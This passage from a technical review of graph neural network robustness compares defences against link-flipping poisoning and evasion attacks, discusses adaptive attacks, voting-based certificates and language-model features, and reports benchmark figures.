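| NoisyGNN | Add random noise inside the network | 26.1 | 49.8 |
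| RobustGCN | Give less weight to uncertain neighbours | 30.2 | 31.6 |

On Cora, GNNGuard performs far better than the other defences, and RobustGCN is no better than having no defence. For one link on Cora, all nine defences had higher error rates under poisoning than under evasion, although the benchmark's text describes poisoning as generally easier to defend against.

GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon is misleading. Linked pages there are usually dissimilar, so GNNGuard removed every link in the graph. Changing links then can't affect any prediction, and since the benchmark attacks only nodes that the model already classifies correctly, the error rate has to be zero. The score doesn't measure how many pages the model classified correctly before the attack. On Squirrel, GNNGuard misclassified 35.73% of targets after one flip under five of the attacks, and almost exactly as many after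 five flips. Since this error rate hardly depends on the attack or the number of flips, it probably has another cause, such as a difference between the model used to select the targets and the one under attack.

With one link on Cora, the optimised evasion attacks fooled GRAND on 12% to 14% of targets, but the naive baseline fooled it on 34%. With five links, the baseline reached 72% and Nettack 52%. A defence can thus appear strong because the attacks used to test it selected the wrong links.

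### When the attacker knows the defence

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by Mujkanovic and colleagues, tested seven of the most popular defences with attacks designed specifically against each one. Most of the defences were no more robust than an undefended GCN or only marginally more so, and some were less robust. Earlier papers had tested defences almost exclusively with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN, which waste much of their budget on links that the defence removes.

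An attacker who knows about a filter can avoid wasting changes that it would undo. Against Jaccard filtering, the attacker can consider only pairs of nodes that share enough words to pass. Against low-rank cleaning, the attacker can look for flips that alter the strongest components of the adjacency matrix, which the cleaning keeps. These restrictions leave fewer options, but a large graph has so many missing links that the attacker can usually still find harmful ones to add.

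Ngo and colleagues reply that in practice neither side knows the other's method, and they leave attacks tailored to each defence outside their benchmark. They did run a version of PR-BCD that takes its gradients from the defended model, and found only marginal differences from the version that uses a fixed GCN. This result doesn't refute the objection, because hard deletion gives the attacker no gradient for a link that falls below the threshold. A standard attack can therefore fail even with full access, and a redesigned one may still succeed.

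The benchmark estimates the risk from an outsider who uses standard tools, while tailored attacks test whether the defence works. Tailored attacks are the better basis for trusting a defence, because the code for these methods is public and the owner can't count on the attacker choosing the wrong one. GRAND's failure against the baseline also shows that an attacker may not need to know the defence.

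Adversarial training builds the attack into the training of the model. It looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ [ max over A′ of L(A′, θ) ],

where A′ ranges over the graphs within the attacker's budget. In each round, the program attacks the current model, for example with projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked graph. This can prepare a model for evasion attacks. Against poisoning it has a basic problem, because it needs a clean graph to start from and the owner may have only the poisoned one. Ngo and colleagues left this type of defence out of the benchmark for that reason.

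### Guarantees

A certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can change a particular prediction. Most certificates for GNNs cover evasion. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends a method for certifying against poisoning from images, where it works well, to graphs.

The method divides the training data into k parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. To certify links, it assigns each link to a part by a hash, a fixed calculation that uses only the features of the link's two ends. Flipping a link therefore affects one part and can change at most one vote. If n₁ models vote for the winning class and n₂ for the runner-up, each changed vote narrows the gap by at most two, so the prediction withstands about

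(n₁ − n₂) / 2

flips, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. With 70 votes against 21, for example, it withstands any 24 flips. The same argument works for labels if the hash assigns each labelled node to a part. The hash has to rely on genuine features, so the guarantee doesn't cover feature attacks.

A vote over k parts cannot withstand more than k/2 flips, so a strong guarantee needs many parts. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, an earlier version with 1,000 parts certified 50% accuracy against 392 changed labels. Graphs have too few labels and links for this. With 40% of the nodes in Cora-ML labelled, 281 parts have an average of four labels each for seven classes. Even with 80 parts, the vote of the GCNs is only about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for one GCN trained on everything. When the links are split into more than 50 parts, hardly any nodes in a part are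 still connected, so each GNN in effect classifies nodes by their features alone and is immune to link changes only because it ignores links.

Gosch and colleagues fill in the missing data separately within each part. To fill in labels, they spread the known labels along the links, then train a GNN and add its most confident predictions as labels. To fill in links, they train a model to predict which nodes should be connected and add the most likely pairs. Each part uses only its own share of the data an attacker could have changed, so one flip still affects only one vote. They report much stronger guarantees than plain partitioning, with competitive accuracy on clean data.

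The guarantee is still limited to k/2 flips. Metattack's usual budget on Cora-ML is 5% of the links, or about 400. Withstanding that many flips would take at least 800 parts, each with about ten real links, and almost everything else in each part would have to be synthetic. The method is therefore better suited to guarantees against a few dozen changes than against a general attack of the usual size. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so it does not cover a single GCN.

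### Features from language models

The benchmark's citation networks describe papers by simple word features. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) tests whether features from a language model make a GNN harder to poison. It combines eight ways of turning text into features with a GCN, GAT or GraphSAGE, and compares the resulting 24 victim models with GNNs that use traditional word features.

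The study used Cora, PubMed, part of an Amazon product network and part of a citation graph of papers from 2023 or later. It included the recent papers because the language models might have seen the older graphs, and their answers, during training. Nettack, SGA and a momentum-based method attacked single nodes. Metattack, DICE and a method that concentrates on vulnerable nodes attacked the whole graph. Three other attacks altered the text of the training nodes by adding typing errors, replacing words or paraphrasing sentences. The attacker knew the graph, the texts and some labels, but not the victim model.

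The next table gives the accuracy (%) of a GCN before and after Metattack changed 20% of the links. TAPE, one of the two most robust methods, has GPT-3.5 explain each text and then fine-tunes a smaller language model on the original text and the explanation.

| Graph | Word features, clean | Word features, attacked | TAPE, clean | TAPE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.02 | 74.60 | 81.74 | 78.02 |
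| PubMed | 86.21 | 74.12 | 93.12 | 84.91 |
| Products | 65.95 | 63.78 | 85.85 | 84.26 |
| Papers from 2023 on | 57.72 | 51.03 | 74.47 | 71.33 |

TAPE loses less accuracy than word features on all four graphs. But most of its large lead after the attack, such as 20 points on the product network, was there before the attack. The attack lowered the GCN's accuracy on that network by 2.2 points with word features and 1.6 points with TAPE. On the other three graphs, TAPE reduced the loss by about three or four points.

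Other language models did not always help. On PubMed, the GCN was slightly less accurate after Metattack with features taken directly from LLaMA-2 (73.05%) than with word features (74.12%). TAPE and E5-Large, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task, gave the best results. Under Nettack with five changes per target, a GCN on the product network was 85.8% accurate with E5-Large and 75.1% accurate with word features. On Cora, even the best method lost about a fifth of its accuracy.

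Ma and colleagues also tested whether prior exposure to the answers could explain the gains. They fine-tuned E5-Large with between 0% and 100% of its training data taken from the test set. More overlap raised accuracy, but the relative loss under attack stayed about the same. Surrogate mismatch is harder to rule out. The link attacks come from a standard software library and were probably computed on a GCN with the traditional features. If so, the mismatch explains part of the apparent robustness, and an attacker who computed the gradients with language-model features might do more damage.

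Text attacks were weaker than link attacks. With word features, the largest relative loss was 7.9% under paraphrasing and 15.5% under Metattack. Combining the two usually did more harm than changing links alone. On PubMed, a GCN with E5-Large features fell from 84.7% under Metattack to 77.1% when the attacker also paraphrased the training texts.

Better features also improve link filtering. Ma and colleagues deleted links between nodes with dissimilar language-model vectors. This is the same idea as Jaccard filtering, but with a better measure of similarity. After Metattack on PubMed, it raised TAPE's accuracy from 84.9% to 94.2%, above its score on the clean graph. On Cora, accuracy barely changed, going from 78.0% to 77.9%. They didn't test an attacker who adds only links between similar texts.

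GraphSAGE was the most robust of the three GNNs under link attacks. This agrees with the benchmark, where Ngo and colleagues found it the most resilient of their undefended models on homophilic graphs. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features, so false neighbours can't dilute the node's own.

### DeepWalk and LINE

An owner who uses DeepWalk or LINE can use only some of these defences. Low-rank cleaning needs only A, so the owner can apply it before learning the vectors. Similarity filters need features, which DeepWalk and LINE ignore but the owner may have.

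Adversarial training also exists for DeepWalk, in a different form. *Adversarial Training Methods for Network Embedding* (2019) moves the node vectors, not the links, in the direction that raises the training loss most:

u′ = u + ε · g / ‖g‖,

where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector u and ε is the size of the step. Training then lowers the loss at the shifted vectors as well as at the original ones. This makes the embedding less sensitive to small shifts in the vectors and can help it generalise. A false link does something else, because it changes the random walks and therefore the pairs of nodes on which DeepWalk trains. Resistance to small shifts offers no direct protection against that.

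Neither the benchmark nor the study by Ma and colleagues tests attacks on DeepWalk or LINE. Two other papers from 2026 cover DeepWalk, but *IGA-LWP* tested its altered graphs only for predicting link weights, and Guo and colleagues only deleted links at random. For gradient attacks on LINE, the main figures are still those that Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues published in 2018. Their tests did not include repeated tuning, hub quotas or defences.
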